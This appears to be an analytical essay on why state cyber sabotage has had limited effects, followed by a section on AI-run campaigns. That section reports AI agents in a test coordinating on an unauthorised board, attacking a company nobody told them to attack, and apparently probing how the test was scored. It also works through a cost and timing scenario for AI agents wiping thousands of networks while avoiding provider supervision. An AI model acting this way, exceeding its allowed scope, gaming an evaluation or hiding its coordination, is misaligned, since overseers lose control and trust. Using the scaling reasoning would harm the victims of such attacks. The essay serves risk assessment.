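Sabotage can remain secret if it looks like an ordinary failure. Stuxnet's victims saw centrifuges break and fast16's saw simulations go wrong, and both problems had more obvious explanations than malware. Even a stopped turbine may not reveal sabotage. At the Polish heating plant, the operators blamed a contractor. This disguise works for slow or small damage, but people will look for the cause of a citywide blackout.

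An attacker's losses from exposure also depend on how much it has built on one secret. The SVR lost every Orion backdoor at once. The domain seizures in August 2026 disabled both QScan and QTRouter, because QTFY had written the domains into the programs, which could not work without them. The exposure of fast16 lost its operators nothing, since its driver doesn't run on Windows 7 or anything newer. Stuxnet's discovery may even have helped the attackers. Zetter writes that Iran's engineers no longer trusted their own computers and equipment afterward, which would have slowed them down without any further attack.

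Groups with steady funding can rebuild after a disruption. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, compares the hijacked networks that the US government has disrupted since 2023. The KV botnet ran for almost two years, and another Chinese network, Raptor Train, ran for more than four. After the KV takedown, Volt Typhoon moved to Silent Train, and a sister network of the KV botnet more than doubled in size. QTFY may also recover. It had built a database of nearly a decade of internet scans, which it used to find targets quickly whenever a new flaw became known. If it still has that database and its staff, it can rebuild from a much better position than it started from in 2018.

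## Whether restraint or limited capability kept effects small

State hackers have spent months or years inside electricity companies and telecoms networks, yet the longest public blackout firmly attributed to them lasted about six hours. One possible reason is that states could do far more damage but hold back because they fear retaliation or would rather keep spying. The other is that the known attacks are already close to the most that hackers can do.

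If states are holding back, their cyberattacks should do more damage when the stakes rise and they fear retaliation less. A government fighting for its survival has little reason to spare the power grid of an enemy that is already bombing its cities. If limited capability is the reason, the damage should stay small even in total war. War is an imperfect test, because a state at war can use missiles instead, and its enemy's defenders will be more alert.

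### The subversive trilemma

The most developed argument that limited capability kept effects small is Maschmeyer's subversive trilemma. Maschmeyer compares hacking to planting a spy in a factory to wreck a machine and make it look like an accident. The spy and the hacker both use the victim's own equipment to do the harm, so they depend on going unnoticed. A victim who notices can arrest the spy, or delete the malware and close the hole it came through.

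He judges an operation by three qualities:

- Speed depends on the time from the start of work to the effect.
- Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- Control covers both the hacked system and the consequences of tampering with it.

Improving an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. Suppose hackers have a year to shut down ten factories. If their superiors cut the time to two months, the hackers must either drop some factories or study all ten less carefully and risk missing something, such as a backup system. If the target is 100 factories, they need access to ten times as many networks, and any victim could discover them. A worm would save time but might spread to the wrong companies. To spare a hospital that shares a network with one of the factories, the hackers need more time or have to leave that factory alone.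 Maschmeyer concludes that hackers can maximise at most two of the three qualities, and that most operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to be of much use.

### Five Russian operations

He tested this theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, which he considers a hard case. Russia is a leading cyber power, its spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian plants used Russian technology. If the trade-offs held Russia back even there, they should matter more elsewhere.

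He ranked severity on the intelligence scholar Loch Johnson's 38-step ladder of covert operations. He judged control by whether the victim found the hackers early, whether the attack worked, how quickly the victim undid it, and whether it hurt anyone else.

| Operation | Preparation | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Severe, but few targets | Staff restored the system within 20 hours |
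| Blackout, 2015 | 19 months | Severe, many people affected | Victims noticed the intruders early and restored power within 6 hours |
| Blackout, 2016 | 31 months | Potentially the most severe, many people affected | The attempt to disable protective relays failed; power returned within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Medium severity, most targets | Spread far beyond Ukraine |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Low severity, few targets | Limited spread; victims could recover their data |

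He rates the strategic value of every operation except NotPetya as negligible. He also reports that all the electricity distributors had discovered the intruders months before the 2015 blackout and done nothing about them. Sandworm therefore succeeded more through luck than stealth.

The pattern fits the theory, but the fit depends partly on when one starts counting preparation time. If one counts only the 12 months between the two blackouts, Sandworm prepared a more ambitious attack in less time, which is the opposite of the expected trade-off. Maschmeyer could reply that the trade-offs apply at a given level of skill and that Sandworm had learned a lot by then. That is reasonable, but it also means that the limits on what attackers can do may loosen as they become more skilled.

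The comparison between BadRabbit and NotPetya has a similar problem. He attributes BadRabbit's longer preparation to an effort to control it better. But he says that work began in September 2016, three months before work on NotPetya began, so the early months can't have been spent correcting NotPetya's mistakes. He acknowledges that none of the five cases tests his prediction that greater speed alone reduces both intensity and control.

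His idea of control also combines two problems that affect attackers differently. In 2016 Sandworm got the relays' network addresses wrong, a mistake that would have stopped any attacker. But NotPetya's spread abroad mattered only because Russia cared about its own companies or about how other countries would respond. The trilemma is therefore a stronger argument for a limit on precise damage than for a limit on damage of any kind.

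### Healey's reply

Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, accepts the trade-offs but thinks they are weaker evidence about the value of hacking than Maschmeyer believes. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022), he points out that American bomber commanders in the Second World War also had to balance speed, intensity and control. Their raids were still enormously destructive, so a trade-off doesn't by itself show that a weapon is weak.

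He would add secrecy as a fourth quality. The SVR worked slowly in the SolarWinds operation to avoid detection. The Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange email servers cared little about secrecy and could work much faster.

Healey also thinks that Maschmeyer pays too little attention to operations that reach thousands of victims through shared software. He suggests that if Russia had still had its SolarWinds access in February 2022, it could have rebooted all the infected systems at once, just after a speech by Vladimir Putin warning the United States to back down. This hypothetical shows how a state could use wide access for a threat rather than subversion, without breaking anything permanently.

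Maschmeyer and Healey also disagree about artificial intelligence. Maschmeyer expected it to help hackers control large operations but also to help defenders detect them. Healey doubts that these effects would cancel out, because few defenders could afford such tools.

He argued that restraint may explain why hacking had looked weak, since states had not been willing to play for higher stakes. In July 2022, he wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine could change that. He also asked whether many small attacks might have a combined effect that studies of single operations miss.

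### Small attacks and the fighting in eastern Ukraine

*Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017) examined small attacks in large numbers, using data on 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 violent events from the conflict in Ukraine between 2013 and 2016. It tested whether hacking by one side made the other fight less, or changed the fighting at all.

For each day they counted four things: attacks by Ukrainian forces, attacks by pro-Russian rebels, and hacking by each side. They then estimated how each count depended on all four counts from earlier days:

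Yₜ = B₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + BₚYₜ₋ₚ + GXₜ + μ₀ + μ₁t + eₜ

Yₜ stands for the four counts on day t, and the B terms measure how strongly the counts on earlier days predict them. Xₜ marks holidays, elections and ceasefires, which might affect both hacking and fighting. The remaining terms are a constant, a time trend and random variation. If a burst of hacking on Monday were usually followed by less shooting on Tuesday, the B terms would show it.

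The researchers found a link between the two armies' attacks. When the rebels attacked more, government attacks also rose, peaking about two days later. After 30 days, rebel attacks accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in government attacks, and government attacks for 12 per cent of the variation in rebel ones. Hacking by either side accounted for 2 per cent at most, which could easily have been chance. The two sides' hackers didn't respond to each other either. The researchers found much the same in Syria's civil war, using data on 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence.

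The result is solid for low-level hacking, although a few supplementary tests show links between hacking and fighting. It is much weaker evidence about what a state can do at its best. One group of pro-Ukrainian volunteers carried out about three quarters of the attacks in the Ukrainian data, which mostly consisted of flooding websites with traffic, blocking them or hacking security cameras. The main analysis stops in February 2015, ten months before the first blackout.

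Kostyuk and Zhukov also interviewed 14 participants and experts about why the hacking had so little effect. Some blamed a shortage of money, coordination or suitable targets, or said that too few Ukrainians were online. Others thought Russia had never seriously tried. Ukraine's telecoms networks generally used Russian hardware and software, so Russia could already spy on them and, even without fearing retaliation, had reason to hold back to protect that access.

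### The test of 2022

The stakes were much higher once Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and many analysts expected hacking on a larger scale than before. In *Cyber, MacGyver, and the Limits of Covert Power*, Martin (2024) quotes General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, who later said that "for a while, we thought this would be a cyberwar".

Two weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Maschmeyer and Kostyuk argued in War on the Rocks' *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'* that a change in the stakes would not change the results of Russian hacking, because Russia would be using the same hackers, with the same skills, against the same kinds of targets. They also asked why Russia had gone to the expense of mobilising an army if hacking were as powerful as people feared.

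By June 2024 Russian hackers had used more than 20 different wipers, which are programs that erase data, in Ukraine. But Maschmeyer found that most wartime attacks aimed for weaker effects than attacks before the invasion had. He thinks the hackers had too little time for anything more elaborate. Ciaran Martin, who set up Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, agrees that hacking fell well short of what the Kremlin wanted, though he notes that other experts think the attack on the satellite company Viasat did significant military harm.

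Maschmeyer discusses four exceptions: the attacks on Viasat, Ukrtelecom and Kyivstar, and the October 2022 attack on the power grid. He explains the Viasat attack by long preparation, the Ukrtelecom attack and probably the Kyivstar one by help from insiders, and the grid attack by what Sandworm had learned from its earlier attacks on the grid. These explanations are plausible, and they suggest that the size of the effects attackers can achieve depends on time, practice and help from insiders.

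Restraint is a poor explanation for the small effects inside Ukraine, where Russia was firing missiles at power stations. Russia had also been willing to do serious damage there before the invasion. Martin describes the destruction of a Ukrainian ammunition depot in 2017 by physical sabotage with very simple tools, and says it had more impact than any Russian cyber operation of the period.

Russia still had a lot to lose outside Ukraine. None of the wipers spread out of control as NotPetya had, which Maschmeyer attributes to deliberate efforts by the hackers. Another self-spreading worm might have hurt Ukraine more, but it could also have hit companies in NATO countries. The war is therefore much better evidence of what Russia would do to Ukraine than of what it could do if it didn't care who else suffered.

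The effects also depended on the defenders. Martin writes that the election commission had its backups, but that a 2017 attack on the poorly protected finance ministry disrupted social security payments. By 2022 Ukrainian defenders had years of experience and Western help. The same attacks might have done more damage in a country without that experience or help.

### Nitro Zeus

The best-known evidence for restraint is an American plan called Nitro Zeus. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) reports that it would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid. The planning gained urgency in 2009 and 2010, when American officials feared that Israel would attack Iran's nuclear sites and draw the United States into war. The United States shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement.

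Thousands of military and intelligence staff worked on the plan, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. At $200,000 a year each, 1,000 people would cost $200 million a year, so either the figure leaves out salaries or most of the staff spent only a short time on the plan. The implants that the hackers placed in Iranian networks could be used for spying or, on the president's order, for an attack.

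American intelligence agencies also had a separate plan to put a worm into Fordo, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and destroy the electronics that powered and controlled its centrifuges. The president could have ordered this as a covert operation without going to war. The agencies set the plan aside when Iran slowed its enrichment during the negotiations.

Both plans show that a capable state can prepare attacks far larger than any it has carried out. But the United States planned to use Nitro Zeus only in a conflict, which didn't come, so not using it was a weak form of restraint. The planners worried about harming civilians, since a power grid is easier to turn off than to turn back on. They also admitted that they knew only roughly how Iran's networks were connected, so the attack might have achieved less than they hoped or done more damage than they intended. The details come from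 the newspaper's interviews and a documentary, and Reuters' *U.S. planned major cyber attack on Iran if diplomacy failed* (2016) only repeats the newspaper's account.

### Triton and the plant that shut itself down

The 2017 attack on a Saudi plant is harder to explain by restraint. The hackers used malware called Triton against the plant's safety instrumented system, the controllers that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous, as Infosec Institute's *Triton Malware Hits Critical Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia* explains. It was the first known attack on such a system, according to CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)*.

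Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems* reports that the hackers could already have stopped the plant, because they had access to the system its operators used to run it. They went on to the safety controllers anyway. Israel Defense's *New Malware Caused Operational Disruption to Critical Infrastructure in Mideast* quotes a statement from FireEye, which investigated and concluded with moderate confidence that the hackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage.

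The TRITON attackers exposed themselves before they could use the malware, because they accidentally caused a shutdown that led the operator to call for an investigation, according to Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON ICS Malware Is Bold and Important*.

People who fear escalation would probably not tamper with equipment that protects workers from explosions and toxic gas. The failure shows how easily one mistake can expose a physical attack, but hackers can correct mistakes. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) reported that the same attackers had broken into a second facility. They had spent almost a year in its networks before reaching a computer used to program the safety system, according to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*. Triton is therefore good evidence that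 such attacks are slow and unreliable, but not that they are impossible.

### Iran's slow response in 2026

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, many analysts expected Iran to retaliate by hacking. Aybars Tuncdogan of King's College London writes for the Modern War Institute that Iranian hackers at first had little visible effect. They later became more active, with disruptive attacks, influence campaigns and operations against poorly protected infrastructure. But hacking never became a major part of Iran's response in the period he covers.

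Restraint may partly explain why the effects were small. The war was unpopular in the United States, and a cyberattack that killed Americans could have increased support for it and for heavier strikes on Iran. But Iran was already firing missiles and drones at Israel, so hacking Israeli infrastructure would hardly have been an escalation.

Tuncdogan thinks Iran had capable hackers but not enough access to the right networks when the war began, so they had to break in while defenders were looking for them. Breaking in can take months or years, because hackers may have to study a network again after every step or wait for an update that introduces a flaw. The United States and Israel had built up access inside Iran long before the war, and reportedly used cameras and communications networks there to locate targets.

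He reaches this conclusion mainly by ruling out the alternatives, since outsiders don't know what access Iran had. Israeli defenders may also have stopped attacks that nobody has reported. Still, the slow increase in activity is what one would expect from hackers who had to start late. If he is right, a lack of preparation limited Iran, and a state that prepared for longer could do more.

### Judging the cases

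| Case | Which explanation fits | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Both | Its makers chose slow damage, but Iran's spare centrifuges limited what faster damage could have achieved |
| Ukrainian blackouts, 2015 and 2016 | Ceiling | Sandworm tried to delay the repairs and probably to damage equipment, with little success |
| NotPetya | Neither | The effects were large |
| Triton | Ceiling | The hackers wanted more than a shutdown and exposed themselves by mistake |
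| SolarWinds | Restraint | Destroying networks would have ended the spying |
| Nitro Zeus | Both | The expected war didn't come, and nobody knows whether the plan would have worked |
| Volt Typhoon | Both | China has had no war to use the access in, and nobody has shown that it could cause outages at many sites |
| Russian attacks since 2022 | Ceiling inside Ukraine, restraint abroad | Russia was already bombing Ukraine but still had reason to avoid damage in NATO countries |
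| Poland, 2025 | Both | Security software stopped a wiper, but the hackers also left the wind and solar farms generating |
| Iran against Israel, 2026 | Ceiling | Iran was already using missiles and probably lacked access |
| Iran against the United States, 2026 | Both | Iran feared a wider war and may also have lacked access |

The clearest evidence that limited capability kept effects small comes from attacks that achieved less than the hackers intended. When nobody ordered an attack, as with Nitro Zeus and Volt Typhoon, we cannot tell whether it would have worked. Limited capability therefore explains most of the disappointing attacks on physical equipment, while restraint probably helps explain why states have attempted so few. Restraint may be more common than the record shows, since governments rarely publish plans they decide not to use.

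### Who would face the same limits

Limits on what cyberattacks can achieve may hold back any attacker, while restraint matters only for one with something to lose. Suppose that over ten years states prepared 20 attacks on power grids and the public heard of one success. The public record would look the same whether leaders approved only four of the attacks and one worked, or approved all 20 and 19 failed without anyone outside noticing.

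An attacker with no reason to hold back would launch all 20. If one attack in four works, five would succeed. If only one in 20 works, the attacker would do no better than the states did. Someone who knew only about the one success could not tell which result to expect.

Limits on capability, even where they are real, don't constrain every attacker equally. Some come from the target. Ukrainian crews could close breakers by hand however good the hackers were, and a mechanical relief valve has no network connection to exploit. Others come from the attackers, such as a lack of time, practice or access, and a more capable attacker could overcome some of these. An attacker that didn't care about retaliation could accept worldwide damage like NotPetya's, but it would still need the correct network addresses to disable Kyiv's protective relays.

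## What the record implies for campaigns run by AI

AI models can now break into simulated company networks without human help, and state hackers have used such models in real operations. But no public case comes close to an AI-run Stuxnet or NotPetya, so any estimate of what an AI-run campaign could do has to draw on the record of human-run operations. That record is most useful for showing what stopped or slowed human hackers. Some of those obstacles would hinder an AI much less, while others would hinder it almost as much.

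### AI in real intrusions

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 had used the model for espionage. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude helped the group find and exploit flaws, move through networks, collect passwords, and sort and copy out data. None of these tasks involved physical equipment, so SolarWinds is a closer comparison than the blackouts.

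Anthropic also found that a Chinese group had used Claude for nine months against Vietnam. The group used it for technical advice and programming, and got into major telecoms companies and government databases. In January, attackers used Claude against a Mexican water utility. Claude identified the utility's monitoring screens, but the attackers failed to reach the operational controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

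In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Agents are models that use software tools to work through long tasks, deciding each step themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

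The intrusion reached only one company, but no earlier case shows so many agents working together. It lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, according to its incident report, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. OpenAI says its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was not involved.

### What the simulated attacks measure

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on practice networks called ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company with about 20 computers. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A third, "Zero Energy", has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in.

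| Range | Model | When AISI reported it | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
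| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11, plus one run cut short by a fault |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model failed at Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the office part of the network. The result therefore revealed little about its industrial skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the first successes a month later. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, which had taken five months to build, in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

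The ranges were easier than real targets. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In the first two ranges, the models started with access to the network. AISI meant to give them less access in Zero Energy, but a configuration error gave them extra access to internal systems, though no passwords, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking requests.

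State hackers have had to stay hidden for months, and these tests hardly measure that. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre as saying the Zero Energy results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, gives the model 52 per cent for evasion, up from 51 for its predecessor, and 100 for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. Models seem to be improving much faster at breaking in than at hiding.

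### Which obstacles AI removes

| Obstacle | Where it mattered | How far AI loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled operators | Possibly SolarWinds | A great deal |
| Preparation time | Ukraine, 2015 | A great deal for study and programming, hardly at all for waiting |
| Exploit supply | WannaCry and NotPetya | A great deal, but for defenders too |
| Knowledge of a specific plant | Kyiv, 2016 | Partly |
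| Physical testing | Stuxnet | Little |
| Control of spread | NotPetya | Could help or hurt |
| The victim's repair crews | Ukraine, 2015 | Little for breakers, more for office computers |

Sandworm spent 14 of its 19 months before the first blackout learning to operate the distributors' equipment. In a laboratory test by the American contractor Booz Allen, AI models took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of a network to its industrial controls. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. A laboratory is simpler than three working electricity companies, but even if a real attack took a hundred times as long, it would take days. Other delays would remain, such as when Stuxnet's makers had to wait for contractors to plug in their laptops and the SVR had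 to wait for customers to install an update.

The supply of exploits is growing quickly. Bahrami and her co-authors cite Anthropic's claim that an early 2026 model found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level. A model at that level can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. OpenAI reports a score of 100 per cent on the ExploitBench test, but *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, says the score fell to 39 per cent on a version with flaws from the previous three months. The lower score is the better guide to how the model would perform on new flaws, and it would still mean many working exploits.

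As Smeets pointed out, most operations don't need new exploits, but worms benefit from them. AI therefore probably increases the risk of another NotPetya more than that of another Stuxnet.

Attackers learn about a plant partly by reading, which models do well, though models can't read what engineers never wrote down. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems and asked for attack plans. The three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90 per cent of the time, but models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. An intruder in a real plant may not get a second try, as the Triton attackers found when their mistake shut the plant down.

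AI would help with some of the errors that testing is meant to catch. Sandworm's tool for disabling the Kyiv relays put network addresses in the wrong order, and a model checking the tool against the protocol's documentation might have caught the error. But Stuxnet's makers would still have needed their test centrifuges, and the rotors would have taken just as long to wear out.

AI could make cyber operations easier or harder to control. NotPetya followed fixed rules and destroyed whatever it reached, while an AI agent could read a few documents on a computer, see that it belonged to a Russian oil company and leave it alone. Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI therefore weakens Maschmeyer's trilemma, because it lets attackers move fast and still choose their targets. They concede that AI may only make the trade-off less severe. But in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents attacked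 a company that nobody had told them to attack, so an attacker who used agents instead of a worm to keep control of an operation could still hit unintended targets.

Repair crews have so far kept most outages short. Bahrami and her colleagues think AI could prolong them by attacking again faster than victims can recover. If a crew needs six hours to restore power and the attacker cuts it every 12, customers are without electricity half the time. But the Ukrainian crews switched to manual operation after the first attack in 2015, and an attacker can't send commands to a breaker that is disconnected from the network. Repeated attacks are more plausible against office computers, which have to go back on the network to be useful. Maersk needed ten days to reinstall its machines, which would have given an AI agent with a working password enough time to wreck them again.

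### SolarWinds with unlimited operators

The SVR could have entered up to 18,000 organisations through SolarWinds' Orion software, and exploited about a hundred. Suppose it had been able to put an AI agent into every organisation it could have entered, and that each network was about as hard to compromise as Zero Energy. AISI's setup error makes the comparison closer, because it let the agent start inside the network, as an intruder who arrives through Orion does.

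Mathur reports a median cost of $168 per successful run for the newer Astra model and $429 for the older one. For 18,000 networks, that comes to between $3 million and $7.7 million. If runs against real networks cost ten times as much, the upper figure would be $77 million, which a large intelligence service could still afford, so labour would no longer limit the operation to a hundred victims.

Even a spy with unlimited operators would have good reason to leave most of the 18,000 networks alone, to keep the campaign secret. If the spy entered all of them and each victim had a 0.5 per cent chance of noticing, as in the earlier example, about 90 would notice. For even odds that nobody noticed, the chance per victim would have to be about one in 26,000.

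An attacker who wanted to destroy data would only have to finish before the victims reacted. Suppose attacking each network takes five hours, the first victim raises the alarm after two hours, and the others need another 24 hours to disconnect Orion.

| Agents running at once | Time to finish all 18,000 networks | Networks finished before Orion is disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 hours | 500 |
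| 1,000 | 90 hours | 5,000 |
| 18,000 | 5 hours | 18,000 |

Every row uses the same total amount of computing, but the damage differs by a factor of 36. AI agents could work in 18,000 networks on the same afternoon, which human operators could not have done, and unlike a conventional wiper they could adapt to each network. Many would fail, particularly in networks that somebody was monitoring, and a company that rents out AI models might notice 18,000 break-ins being run from its own servers.

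The attacker could avoid that supervision by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that such models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. But AISI warns that open models may not repeat the latest jumps in capability. The attacker would also need enough hardware to run thousands of copies at once.

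None of this would have caused a blackout, unless the agents found the necessary engineering knowledge on the victims' computers.

### How risk modellers use past cases

Some researchers try to estimate future harm from cases like these, often starting by sorting attackers by ability. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-tier scale of "operational capacity" (OC), from OC1 for amateur attempts to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. Stuxnet belongs at the top, and the former employee who shut down a water plant in Kansas belongs near the bottom. Researchers can then ask whether AI would let an attacker in one tier do what previously took the resources of a higher one.

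Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, including ransomware by an OC3 group and the disruption of infrastructure by an OC4 group. Each model multiplies four quantities:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

If ten groups each try twice a year, succeed one time in ten and do $50 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 15 per cent, it becomes $300 million. (These numbers are invented.)

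The researchers drew on past cases, threat reports and expert review to set starting values for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how each value would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and these tended to predict less extra risk than the humans did. A computer simulation combined the answers into a range of outcomes.

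In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 increased the expected damage. No single one of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attempts than about probabilities, and case studies are little help in estimating attempts because failed ones rarely become public. Damage per success is also uncertain. Using $10 billion instead of $3.2 billion for NotPetya would roughly triple the result of any model that relied on that figure.

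Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses historical cases without doing calculations from them. Chin maps the steps from an AI capability to a catastrophe, then compares the result with one historical precedent and discusses where they differ. This makes the assumptions easy to see, but the conclusion depends heavily on which precedent is chosen. An AI attack looks far more dangerous when compared with NotPetya than with the hour-long blackout in Kyiv.

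### Does the reference class fit?

The record may understate what AI could do because human hackers seldom attacked many places at once. In the earlier example of 50 substations that each needed two weeks of an engineer's time, ten engineers took ten weeks, while fifty copies of an equally good model would need two weeks. The attackers in the record also risked military strikes or sanctions against their countries. A criminal group with an open model, or an AI system acting on nobody's orders, might have no territory or economy to target. Successful operations that nobody has discovered are missing from the record too.

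The models are also changing faster than new cases arrive. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow more than tenfold in 16 months, the time the SVR spent preparing the SolarWinds operation. AISI doesn't treat the trend as a forecast, but it said in December that its latest results were a minimum.

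But states had help that an AI might lack. Stuxnet and probably the Kyivstar attack relied on insiders, and in Caracas soldiers captured the president. A short power cut would be of little use to a campaign with no army to take advantage of it.

Defenders will also have more warning, and they have the same tools. In a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency in 2025, automated systems found 86 per cent of the flaws planted in a large body of software and fixed 68 per cent. AISI used AI models to search a test version of its own computing platform and found a mistake that would have let intruders impersonate other users. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI, a research group, point out that no cyber catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, although it was about as good at hacking as the model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release widely. This is somewhat reassuring, but a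 few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence, because Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for five years.

Bahrami and her co-authors expect AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because attackers can use it without the purchasing rules and compliance checks that slow defenders down. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews 18 arguments about who has the advantage, along with 48 other claims about cyber conflict, and concludes that there is no single answer. Bahrami and her colleagues are probably right about small water utilities, which often lack the staff to install an update, but large technology companies are in a much better position.

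How well the record applies to AI-run campaigns depends mostly on who runs them. A state that adds AI to its existing hackers keeps its spies, its army and its fear of retaliation, so past cases are a reasonable starting point, assuming more targets and shorter preparation. They are a much weaker guide to an attacker without a state behind it. Such an attacker would find precise sabotage harder than Stuxnet's makers did, but might be far more willing to release something like NotPetya.

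### What so few cases can support

Four attacks on electricity grids in Ukraine and Poland have a published outcome, and none of them cut off customers for as long as a day. Four attacks are too few to show that hackers can't cause blackouts that long. If each attack had a 53 per cent chance of causing one, all four would still fail about one time in 20, since 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore can't rule out that half of such attacks would succeed. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation implies, because the calculation treats the attacks as independent, and Sandworm carried out at least the three in Ukraine.

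Hackers' ability to control physical damage also looks better if the cases studied include operations against Iran than if they cover only Ukraine. Bahrami and her colleagues list several operations against Iran that they attribute to Israel. Hackers disabled about 80 per cent of Iran's more than 4,300 petrol stations in October 2021 and about 70 per cent in December 2023. In June 2022 they caused a spill of molten steel and a fire at a steelworks, after checking through its cameras that the floor was clear.

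NotPetya shows that code prepared in about six months can do billions of dollars of damage, and an attacker with better tools could presumably do at least as much. Failed operations can reveal specific mistakes, such as a reversed address or an overlooked backup, and we can then consider whether an AI would make them too. But these cases don't establish how likely an AI-run campaign is to succeed, or the most damage it could do.
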